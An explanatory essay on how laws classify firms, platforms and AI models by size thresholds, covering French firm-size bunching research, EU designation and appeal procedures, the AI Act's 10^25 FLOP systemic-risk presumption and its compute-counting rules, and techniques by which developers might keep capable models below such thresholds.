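# How laws designate large AI systems and platforms by size, and how those rules are evaded and contested

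## What designation by a number is, and how companies respond to it

Many laws treat large companies more strictly than small ones, and they often define "large" with a number. France puts extra labour duties on firms with at least 50 employees. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU's AI Act sorts AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Since 2022, lawmakers in the EU, the United Kingdom and several American states have written thresholds like these into rules for AI and online services. Companies have responded by disputing the counts, redesigning products and going to court.

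Designation is a formal decision by an authority that a named model, service or company belongs in a class with extra duties. Some laws instead use automatic classification, which requires no decision. Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, a developer enters the class once it trains a large enough model, even if no official knows about it. The difference matters most to a company that wants to object, because a formal decision gives it something to challenge.

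### Why laws use a number

Lawmakers usually worry about things that are hard to measure, such as the chance that a model helps somebody build a weapon or the power a platform has over the shops that sell through it. So they pick something they can count that tends to correlate with the thing they worry about.

For AI models, laws usually measure size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is easily confused with FLOP per second, a measure of a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, about 1,000 such chips would take a year to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In practice it would take longer, because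 real training runs fall short of the rated speed.

Heim and Koessler think training compute is the best first filter available. A developer can easily estimate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without learning the model's secrets. Training cost rises with compute, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Testing directly for dangerous abilities would track risk better, but it is much harder and can't be done until a model has been built.

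A compute threshold catches some models that took enormous compute but are fairly harmless (false positives), and misses some that took little but are dangerous (false negatives). Lowering it reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. The threshold also becomes outdated as better training methods reduce the compute that a given ability requires. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk, and concludes that a compute threshold should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler agree, and would use the threshold mainly to trigger notification and testing. Under that plan, a false positive means some paperwork and evaluations for the developer. A false negative is worse, because the threshold gives nobody a reason to examine the model.

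### Four ways to write the rule

Laws differ in how much they let the number decide.

- A conclusive threshold settles the matter. A platform above the Digital Services Act's 45 million users cannot get out by showing that it is harmless.
- A rebuttable presumption puts the company in the class unless it shows that the reason for the rule does not apply to it. The EU's Digital Markets Act presumes that a company with enough revenue and users is a "gatekeeper", one that business users depend on to reach their customers, and lets the company argue otherwise.
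- A number can come with further conditions. The UK's Online Safety Act combines user counts with product features, such as a system that recommends content.
- Discretionary designation lets an authority put an entity in the class on qualitative grounds, even below the number. The European Commission can do this under the AI Act to a model that took less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

One law can use several of these at once. The AI Act, for example, combines a presumption with a discretionary power. Leaving room for argument should mean fewer misclassified companies, but it also means slower decisions and more legal work. A conclusive threshold is quick to apply, but companies can still dispute the count, and any disputes are then about that.

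### Staying below the limit

A company near a limit has roughly three options. It can hire fewer people or train a smaller model. It can reorganize on paper, so that the same people do the same work but no single legal entity reaches the limit. Or it can misreport its numbers.

Companies avoid a threshold when they make real changes or lawfully rearrange themselves to stay below it. They evade it, in the strict sense, when they misreport or conceal the number. Threshold-aware engineering is a form of avoidance in which a company designs a product, a training process or a corporate structure so that the measured quantity stays below the limit. Segmentation means dividing one service, model or company into parts that each fall below it. Lawmakers often write rules for adding the parts back together. In France, a court ruling or an agreement can join several companies into one "economic and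 social unit" and pool their headcounts, as *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif* (Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah, 2025), a study for the government advisory body France Stratégie, explains.

Avoiding a threshold does not always defeat the rule's purpose. Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are fairly hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute generally gets a less capable and therefore less risky model. But if a developer can lower the compute count without losing capability, it can legally avoid the rule with a model that is just as risky.

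### Bunching

Companies rarely say that they stopped growing to avoid a rule, so economists look for evidence in the number of firms at each size. The method, which Kleven (2016) reviews in *Bunching*, fits a smooth curve to these counts, leaving out the sizes close to the limit, and uses the curve to estimate how many firms would be near the limit without the rule. An excess of firms just below the limit, compared with this estimate, is called bunching, and it usually comes with a shortage just above.

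Kleven distinguishes kinks, where the slope of a firm's options changes, from notches, where the level jumps. A higher tax rate on each euro above a threshold creates a kink. A rule that imposes a set of duties at the 50th employee creates a notch. Notches give firms a strong reason to stay just below the threshold, because a firm slightly over it can be worse off than one slightly under it.

Firms may cluster just below a size limit because they stopped hiring, split up or lied about their size, and the cluster alone doesn't show which. Economists have studied this problem for a decade using France's 50-employee rule.

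### The French 50-employee rule

In the years the main studies cover, a French firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. After 2017 France merged works councils with other staff bodies, but the profit-sharing duty still starts at 50. Some of the burden, such as managers' time spent on these bodies, is very hard to measure directly. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) tried to infer the total burden from what firms gave up to avoid the rule.

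In their model a manager of ability α with n workers produces αf(n) and pays each worker a wage w. Above 49 workers, labour costs τw per head, with τ slightly over 1, and the firm also pays a fixed cost F. Some manager is exactly indifferent between stopping at 49 and growing to the best larger size:

$$\alpha f(49) - 49w = \alpha f(n) - \tau w n - F$$

Managers slightly less able than this one stop at 49 workers, while more able ones grow past 49 and pay the extra costs. The model therefore predicts a cluster of firms at 49 and a gap just above. Beyond the gap, it predicts fewer firms of each size than the trend below 49 implies, because higher labour costs make every large firm a bit smaller. This trend is a power law, which is a straight line when firm size and the number of firms are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Researchers can work out the cost per worker from the drop in the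 line after 49, and the fixed cost from the cluster and the gap.

Tax data on manufacturers fit this well. About 12% of firms with exactly 49 employees had 49 again the next year, compared with 4% of firms at 47 and 2% of firms at 52. For 2000, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rule worked like a 2.3% tax on labour and that the gap ran up to about 59 employees. They were surprised to find a negative fixed cost, −0.94 of one worker's wage. Perhaps firms learn something useful from the record-keeping. The total cost at the 50th worker is then 50 × 0.023 − 0.94, or about a fifth of one worker's wage, and rises with each additional worker.

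The headline estimate in *Size-based regulations and firm growth* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2017) is a loss of 3.4% of GDP, mainly through unemployment, because French wages do not fall far enough to absorb the cost. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3%. The tax estimate depends on an assumption about returns to scale, or how fast output grows with staff. Other plausible values put the tax between 0.7% and 5.9%, although the GDP estimate changed little when recalculated with the value that gives 5.9%. These estimates do not show that the duties are excessive, because the paper did not measure their public benefits, which it acknowledges could outweigh the cost.

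Garicano and colleagues doubted that firms were simply lying about their headcount, because workers are hard to hide, penalties are heavy, and France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. They also checked whether firms were splitting into smaller companies to stay under the threshold. Stand-alone firms showed the same break at 50 employees as subsidiaries did, so splitting could not fully explain it.

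Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) reached nearly the opposite view in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* by using a different data source. Employers fill in the headcount in the tax records themselves. Askenazy and colleagues recalculated it from social security records, which list every employee separately, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

They then compared the two numbers firm by firm. Employers' headcounts were often inaccurate at all sizes, and about half of firms reported too few people even where it gained them nothing. Close to 50 employees, that share rose to about 70%. The pattern of errors is hard to explain as honest mistakes. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms that really had 50, by exactly two among firms with 51, and so on, with traces still visible in firms more than 20 employees over the limit. Over-reporting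 showed no such jumps, though it should have if the errors were random.

Under-reporting its workforce on the tax form can help a firm avoid labour-law duties, even though those duties legally depend on a different count, in full-time equivalents. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, point out that the number on the form does not affect the tax, so nobody checks it and a false figure brings no tax penalty. Yet it is often the only figure on the firm's size that outsiders can see, including unions looking for firms that should have a works council. The share of firms with a council jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared size reaches 50, but does not jump when the true full-time equivalent reaches 50.

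Counting employees as the law required was also difficult. In one case, workers claimed profit-sharing payments from a firm that had not set up a plan in 2005. An auditor for the works council put the firm's November 2004 workforce at 50.31, while the employer's auditor put it at 49.98. France's supreme civil court decided the question in the workers' favor in June 2017.

Misreporting explains the spike, but the cost estimate may still hold. Garicano and colleagues had also tried social security data. They found a smaller jump but much the same cost, because their estimate depends mostly on the drop in the firm-size distribution past 49 employees and only partly on the cluster of firms at 49. However, Askenazy and colleagues found that firms declaring 49 employees grew about as much as firms declaring 50 or more. Firms above the limit earned about €1,100 less profit per employee, but most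 of the difference went to works councils and profit-sharing, so it was largely a transfer to staff. Askenazy and colleagues consider their evidence only suggestive.

The France Stratégie study supports Askenazy on the spike, but Garicano may be partly right about growth. In the 2018 tax data, Mikayelyan and colleagues counted 1,213 firms with 49 employees and 537 with 50. In the social security data they saw no marked pile-up. But when they fitted a straight line to the sizes well away from the limit, they found about 4,370 more firms with between 30 and 49 employees than the line predicts, on average over 2015 to 2022. If all of those firms had grown to 50 or more employees, France would have had 15% more firms of that size in 2018. This does not establish that the rule is responsible, since firm sizes may depart from a straight line for other reasons. The researchers looked for firms forming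 subsidiaries, buying machines instead of hiring, or relying on trainees and apprentices, who do not count toward the limit. They found no sign of these practices, though they had no data on subcontracting.

A 2019 reform, in force since 2020, made the duties apply only after a firm has stayed at or above the limit for five consecutive years. The reform had no visible effect in the social security data. In the tax data, the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees became smaller, but this began before 2020, so the reform cannot fully explain it. Since 2018 the social security agency has also sent each firm an official headcount, which may make it harder for firms to report a wrong one.

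Most of the spike looks like evasion, though there may also be a modest real effect spread over firms well below the limit. This became clear only from records that employers could not easily manipulate. Bunching analysis also requires thousands of firms. There are only dozens of very large platforms and leading AI developers, so evidence about them has to come from individual cases.

### How a company contests its status in the EU

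The European Commission, the EU's executive, makes designation decisions under the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act, and companies can first object to the Commission itself. A company facing a rebuttable presumption can argue that the reason for the rule does not apply to it, while one facing a conclusive threshold can mostly dispute only the count or whether the law covers its type of product.

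If the Commission decides against it, the company has two months to bring an action for annulment at the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts in Luxembourg. The company can challenge only an act of an EU body that is intended to produce binding legal effects (Mertel 2023, *Direct Actions before the General Court*). A designation decision addressed to the company qualifies. Automatic classification is harder to challenge because there may be no such decision until the Commission rejects the company's arguments or fines it.

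An annulled decision is legally treated as if it had never existed. Cases last about 20 months on average, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *About the General Court*, and the duties apply in the meantime because filing a case does not suspend them. The company can ask for interim measures, an order that suspends the decision until judgment. To get this order, it must show a plausible case and a risk of serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and the judge also weighs the opposing interests. Financial loss alone rarely counts as irreparable.

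The losing party can appeal to the higher Court of Justice, but only on questions of law, so it cannot use the appeal to reargue how many users a service has. The deadline is two months, plus ten days for distance, and an appeal does not suspend the judgment (Nijahr 2024, *Practical tips*). About a quarter of General Court decisions are appealed and a quarter of those appeals succeed, so the Court of Justice overturns roughly 6% of the General Court's rulings.

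## The EU AI Act: a training-compute threshold that the provider can contest

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates many AI systems by their use, such as hiring or policing. It also regulates the large models these systems run on. Its strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market at any given time.

A company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Open-source developers normally don't have to write technical documentation for regulators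 or for businesses that build on the model, but they lose this exemption if the model has systemic risk, which gives them a further reason to avoid the classification.

*Article 51* and *Article 52* of the Act set out which models these are and how a company can object. Much of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which appeared two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a company that departs from them should expect a dispute.

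### Which models can be in the class

Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it gives no test for this, so the Commission uses compute here too. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) typically takes about that much compute.

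A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech, play chess or simulate the weather. The presumption of systemic risk therefore never applies to an enormous weather model, so the company that provides it has nothing to rebut. Conversely, an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10²³ FLOP.

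### The presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The Commission can also decide that a model has systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

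So the legal criterion is capability, and compute is only evidence of it. The company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, which the Act calls the provider, can rebut the compute evidence with stronger evidence.

Read literally, Article 51 also covers a model that matches the best ones but took only half as much compute. It contains no presumption that a model below 10²⁵ FLOP lacks high-impact capabilities. However, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the Act, providers of models below the threshold do not have to notify the Commission or follow the extra safety rules unless the Commission designates their model. A company whose model took just under 10²⁵ FLOP to train can therefore treat the threshold as a fairly safe harbour, even if the model is as capable as a competitor's just above it.

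Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that it adopts itself, without amending the law through the full legislative process. It can add benchmarks the same way, so that test scores would count alongside compute.

### Notification, often before the model exists

A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model passes the threshold or it becomes known that the model will pass it. This is usually known before the model passes the threshold, because companies reserve chips and money for a large training run well in advance.

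The Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, in which the model learns its general abilities from a huge amount of data. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider must track compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, in case the total later rises above the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

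If the Commission finds out that a provider didn't notify it of a model that meets the condition in Article 51, it can designate the model and fine the provider for the missing notification. The safety duties then count as having applied since the model met that condition.

The total can keep rising after release because of how the Commission defines a model. It regards everything that the same provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If a company releases a model, trains it further for six months and sells the result under a new name, the compute for the extra training goes on the same account. This blocks an easy form of segmentation, in which a company would call each version a new model and start counting again from zero. (Another company that modifies the model comes under a separate rule, which depends on whether it used more than a third of the original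 compute.)

This broad definition can also help a company, because models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the Commission's FAQ, this transitional period may also cover a new "release" if the provider built it from an older pre-training run. Outsiders often can't tell whether it did, since companies rarely publish such details of their training.

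### How a provider argues against classification

Article 52 lets a provider send arguments with its notification. These must show that the model, because of its specific characteristics, "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments.

The most obvious argument is that the model isn't capable enough. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them should not be in the class. For example, a company might use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train an inefficient design that scores far below the leading models on standard tests. The Commission wants to see benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add anything else that bears on capability, including the model's architecture, parameter count and training data, and the tools it will be able to use. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so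 a company that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would presumably find it easier to make its case than one that used ten times as much.

A provider that notifies the Commission before training has finished has no benchmark results, but it can submit forecasts instead, for example by testing a series of smaller models and extrapolating from the trend. These forecasts may be wrong, but according to the FAQ, the Commission may consider evidence that arrives after the notification and, if the evidence is uncertain, include conditions for a later reassessment in its decision.

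The provider bears the burden of proof. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments", and under the guidelines the Commission checks whether these "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The word "manifestly" also appears in the Digital Markets Act, where TikTok's owner went to court over its meaning. Because the word does not appear in Article 52, a provider whose challenge failed might argue in court that the Commission had demanded more than the AI Act does. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, because Article 52 itself treats successful challenges as exceptional.

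Providers also can't easily know in advance what they will have to prove. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and it says explicitly that "most advanced" does not mean a fixed level of capability. The guidelines do not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or how far behind them a model must be for a challenge to succeed. A company that trains a model for many months also has to guess how capable its competitors' models will be when it finishes.

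If the threshold stays the same, rebuttal should become easier as the best models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have been among the best in 2024 but far behind them two years later. But Articles 51 and 52 do not describe how a model leaves the class when newer models overtake it. The Commission compares the model with others as of the time of notification, and only providers whose models the Commission designated have the formal right to a reassessment, described below. The flexibility in the FAQ may fill this gap, but that depends on the Commission's goodwill.

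A provider could also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities and argue that it poses no systemic risk anyway. The Commission has closed off the most natural version of this argument, which is that the company has made the model safe. Filters, refusals to answer dangerous questions and similar safeguards are no ground for release from the class, whether the company has already built them or only plans to. The Commission's reasoning is that these measures reduce a risk that the model still has, so someone must keep checking that they work. It counts them towards the provider's duty to reduce risk. This seems right to me as a matter of design, if not

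 an obvious reading of the text, because a company that could leave the class by adding safeguards would no longer have a duty to maintain them. The guidelines give no example of an argument of this kind that would succeed.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft of the decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons, but Article 52 sets no deadline for it. The provider has to comply while it waits, so it may do months of safety work even if the Commission eventually accepts its arguments. In that case, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition in Article 51.

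A successful challenge isn't necessarily final. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that it gave substantially wrong or incomplete information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the same model later on other grounds.

### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model that took less than 10²⁵ FLOP if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

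- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the compute used for training, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses in the EU
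- the number of registered end users

Under the criterion on business reach, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. That is a small number for a popular model, but reaching it does not put a model in the class, because the Commission still has to weigh the criteria and decide. If 10,000 accounting firms used a modest model to summarize invoices, the presumption would apply, but the Commission could reasonably decide not to designate the model.

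The criterion on autonomy and tools may matter more as companies use models as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. The Commission notes in its FAQ that these factors can be decisive for a designation. Training compute is a poor measure of them, because a developer can give an existing model better tools without training it much further.

After an Annex XIII designation, the duties start when the Commission informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. To argue that the original decision was wrong, it has to go to the General Court instead, within two months. If the Commission keeps the designation after a reassessment, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

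Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### What counts as training compute

The threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training, and developers could easily disagree about what that includes. The European Commission's guidelines generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating some of the training data.

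The provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by an AI model, unless that data is publicly accessible. This includes the compute for samples it discards. If the provider generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it had to generate them all to find those 10.

Counting the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data can put a model above the threshold. Suppose a company uses 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, 0.6 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning and 1.2 × 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data, of which it keeps a tenth. The total is 10.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above the threshold. If the company had to count only the compute for the samples it kept, the total would be about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would not have to notify anyone.

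The provider must also count the compute used to produce any existing weights (essentially, parameters) that it builds into the model. If it merges two trained models, it adds up the compute of both. Otherwise a company could avoid the threshold by training two models that each fall below it and then merging them.

Several kinds of compute do not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data
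- testing the model, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour
- exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the company discards, even if its staff learned something from them
- training the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains a model on the outputs of another one
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training
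- repeating calculations to save memory

Some of these exclusions are easy to defend. Counting the compute used for safety tests, for instance, would penalize companies for testing. The exclusion for distillation is more questionable. A small model can gain much of its ability from a model that took far more compute to train, so the exclusion gives developers one of several ways to build a capable model below the threshold.

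### Two formulas

A provider may use any reasonable method to estimate its compute, and the guidelines describe two. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak speed the chips reach. A company knows N, L and H quite precisely. U is harder to estimate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

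The architecture-based method starts from the model. For large language models of the common "dense" type, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, a good approximation is:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

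One of the Commission's own examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (3.8 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.5 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is less than a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By the same formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

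All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Many developers use less precise numbers because chips can process them faster, but this does not reduce the count.

### The 30% error margin

The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. This matters most for companies near the threshold. If a provider estimates 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be between 0.56 × 10²⁵ and 1.04 × 10²⁵. At the top of that range, the model would be above the threshold, but the provider would not have notified the Commission, even though its estimate was acceptable.

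This can happen with any estimate between about 0.77 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁵ FLOP. An estimate can also be too high, so a company that reports 1.4 × 10²⁵ might have used 0.98 × 10²⁵. For comparison, the two auditors who disagreed about whether a French firm had 50 employees had counts less than 1% apart.

Article 51 refers to the compute actually used, so the margin does not raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider that later finds it has passed the threshold must notify the Commission. A provider also cannot honestly pick the lowest figure in the range if it believes the true one is higher. But a company that wanted to stay out of the class could choose slightly favourable assumptions at each step, and bad faith would be difficult to prove. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, but a provider below the threshold sends no notification, so the Commission would probably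 see these assumptions only if it asked.

### What has happened since enforcement began

The Commission has been able to designate models and rule on providers' arguments since 2 August 2025. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines took effect on 2 August 2026. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list that Article 52 requires. There also appears to be no confirmed public case of the Commission designating a model or of a provider rebutting the presumption.

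In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission announced the start of enforcement and new tools for complaints and whistleblowers, but did not mention a list of models. It also said that the Scientific Panel had only recently met for the first time, which may partly explain the lack of designations.

The class may still contain models. A model enters it without any decision, and Article 52 does not require the Commission to announce that it has accepted or rejected a provider's arguments. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes a year of "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models and calls these talks its first tool of choice. A company could have disputed its status there without outsiders finding out.

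The Commission's first formal requests for information also suggest that it knows which providers it considers to be in the class. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and notes that the Commission has not named the recipients. Without the list, businesses that build on a model can't easily check whether it is in the class, and researchers can't easily check whether the threshold picks out the right models.

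A regulation amending the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the official text of Article 51 as of that date still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The July 2025 guidelines also appear to be unchanged.

Many people think the threshold is out of date. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission wrote that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, and that training one cost tens of millions of euros. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

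It is unclear whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. The class is meant to contain the most advanced models. As these use more compute, a fixed threshold also covers models well behind them, which is a reason to raise it. But a higher threshold could miss efficiently trained models that are dangerous even if they are not among the most advanced. Companies planning a training run would also prefer a stable threshold.

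While the threshold stays at 10²⁵ FLOP, providers whose models have fallen behind the most advanced ones must rely on the rebuttal procedure instead of an updated threshold. Each provider must gather its own evidence, persuade the Commission separately, and comply while it waits. The Commission would have to assess all these cases, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

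## How a capable model can stay below a training-compute threshold

The AI Act's rebuttal procedure is for models above 10²⁵ FLOP that turn out not to be very capable. The Act can cover a very capable model below the threshold only if the Commission designates it. The provider doesn't have to notify anyone, so the Commission has to find the model another way.

A capable model can stay below a training-compute threshold because training compute measures only how much arithmetic went into the model, and capability also depends on other things. With the same methods and similar data, more compute usually produces better results, a regularity known as a scaling law. But a developer can also improve a model by finding better methods, starting from what an earlier model has learned, or letting the model do more computation each time somebody uses it.

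Compute helps to predict a model's average score over many tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict the score on any single task, according to a 2025 study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. This is a problem for lawmakers who worry about specific abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes the main techniques and proposes a fix for each. It covers the law as of December 2024, when the Commission had not yet published its guidelines and the United States still required developers to report models above 10²⁶ operations under Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commission has since answered some of the questions about the EU in its guidelines.

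### Fine-tuning

Suppose a developer has a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and wants a better one. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be above the EU threshold. The developer could instead train the old model further with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a law counted only the first training run, the improved model would stay below the threshold.

Under EU rules, a developer cannot use this route with its own model, because the Commission adds the compute from later training to the original total. The American order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have counted it only for models already above 10²⁶ operations.

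Pistillo and Villalobos did not want regulators to count all fine-tuning. It usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, and by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They looked for a line between ordinary fine-tuning and retraining in disguise, and based it on the smallest improvement that a researcher could reliably detect. The measure is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In the experiments they used, loss fell roughly in proportion to compute to the power −0.15, and it varied by about 1% by chance, so a real improvement would have to be about 2%. The compute needed for that is:

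$$\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{old}}} = 0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. Fine-tuning would count towards the threshold once it exceeded 15% of the original compute, whether in a single round or over several rounds combined.

The calculation counts a FLOP of fine-tuning the same as a FLOP of pre-training, but well-chosen fine-tuning can improve a model much more per FLOP. The Joint Research Centre's compute study cites a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a standard test of mathematical reasoning rose from 45% to 68% after extra training equal to about 2% of its original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge similar exceptions. The EU's rule has the same weakness even though it counts all training compute. A model at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP can receive another 2 × 10²³ FLOP of very effective fine-tuning and still be well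 below the threshold.

### Expanding or combining existing models

In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, copies its parameters into part of a larger one, and then trains the larger one. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, this method used 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch.

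In the EU, the developer must count the compute used to train any existing weights, not just the compute for the second stage. Expansion can still keep a model below the threshold because it reduces the total. If a model would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch and expansion halves the compute, the developer can get an equally good model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious. In effect, this converts the actual compute C into the compute that the same model would have needed without the technique:

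$$C_{\text{adjusted}} = \frac{C}{1-s}$$

Here s is the share saved. With s = 0.5, the model above counts as 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is in the class.

But nobody knows s very well. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure it, and a developer would have an incentive to argue for a low value. It is also unclear why expansion should get its own threshold when better data or a better architecture saves compute too. A regulator that tried to adjust for every improvement would have to keep estimating how much compute each model would have needed with some older standard method.

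A developer can join several finished models into a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parts for each token. The Joint Research Centre's compute study considered a combination of ten models and suggested counting only the part that took the most compute, because the combination is not ten times as capable as one model. Under that rule, a combination of ten models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would stay below the threshold. The study acknowledged that developers could hide compute this way but found no evidence that the practice would become common. The Commission chose to add up the compute of all the parts, which prevents this but can overstate what the combined model can do.

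### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" or parent model, which is usually larger. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent, but it counts the compute used to generate training data unless the data is publicly accessible (see the previous section). This distinction alone can determine whether a distilled model is above the threshold.

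Take a student with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. Its own training costs:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is below 10²⁵, even if its parent took 5 × 10²⁵. Now suppose that the parent has a trillion active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) and that the developer had it write all 10 trillion tokens privately. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the data costs:

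$$2 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{13} = 2 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

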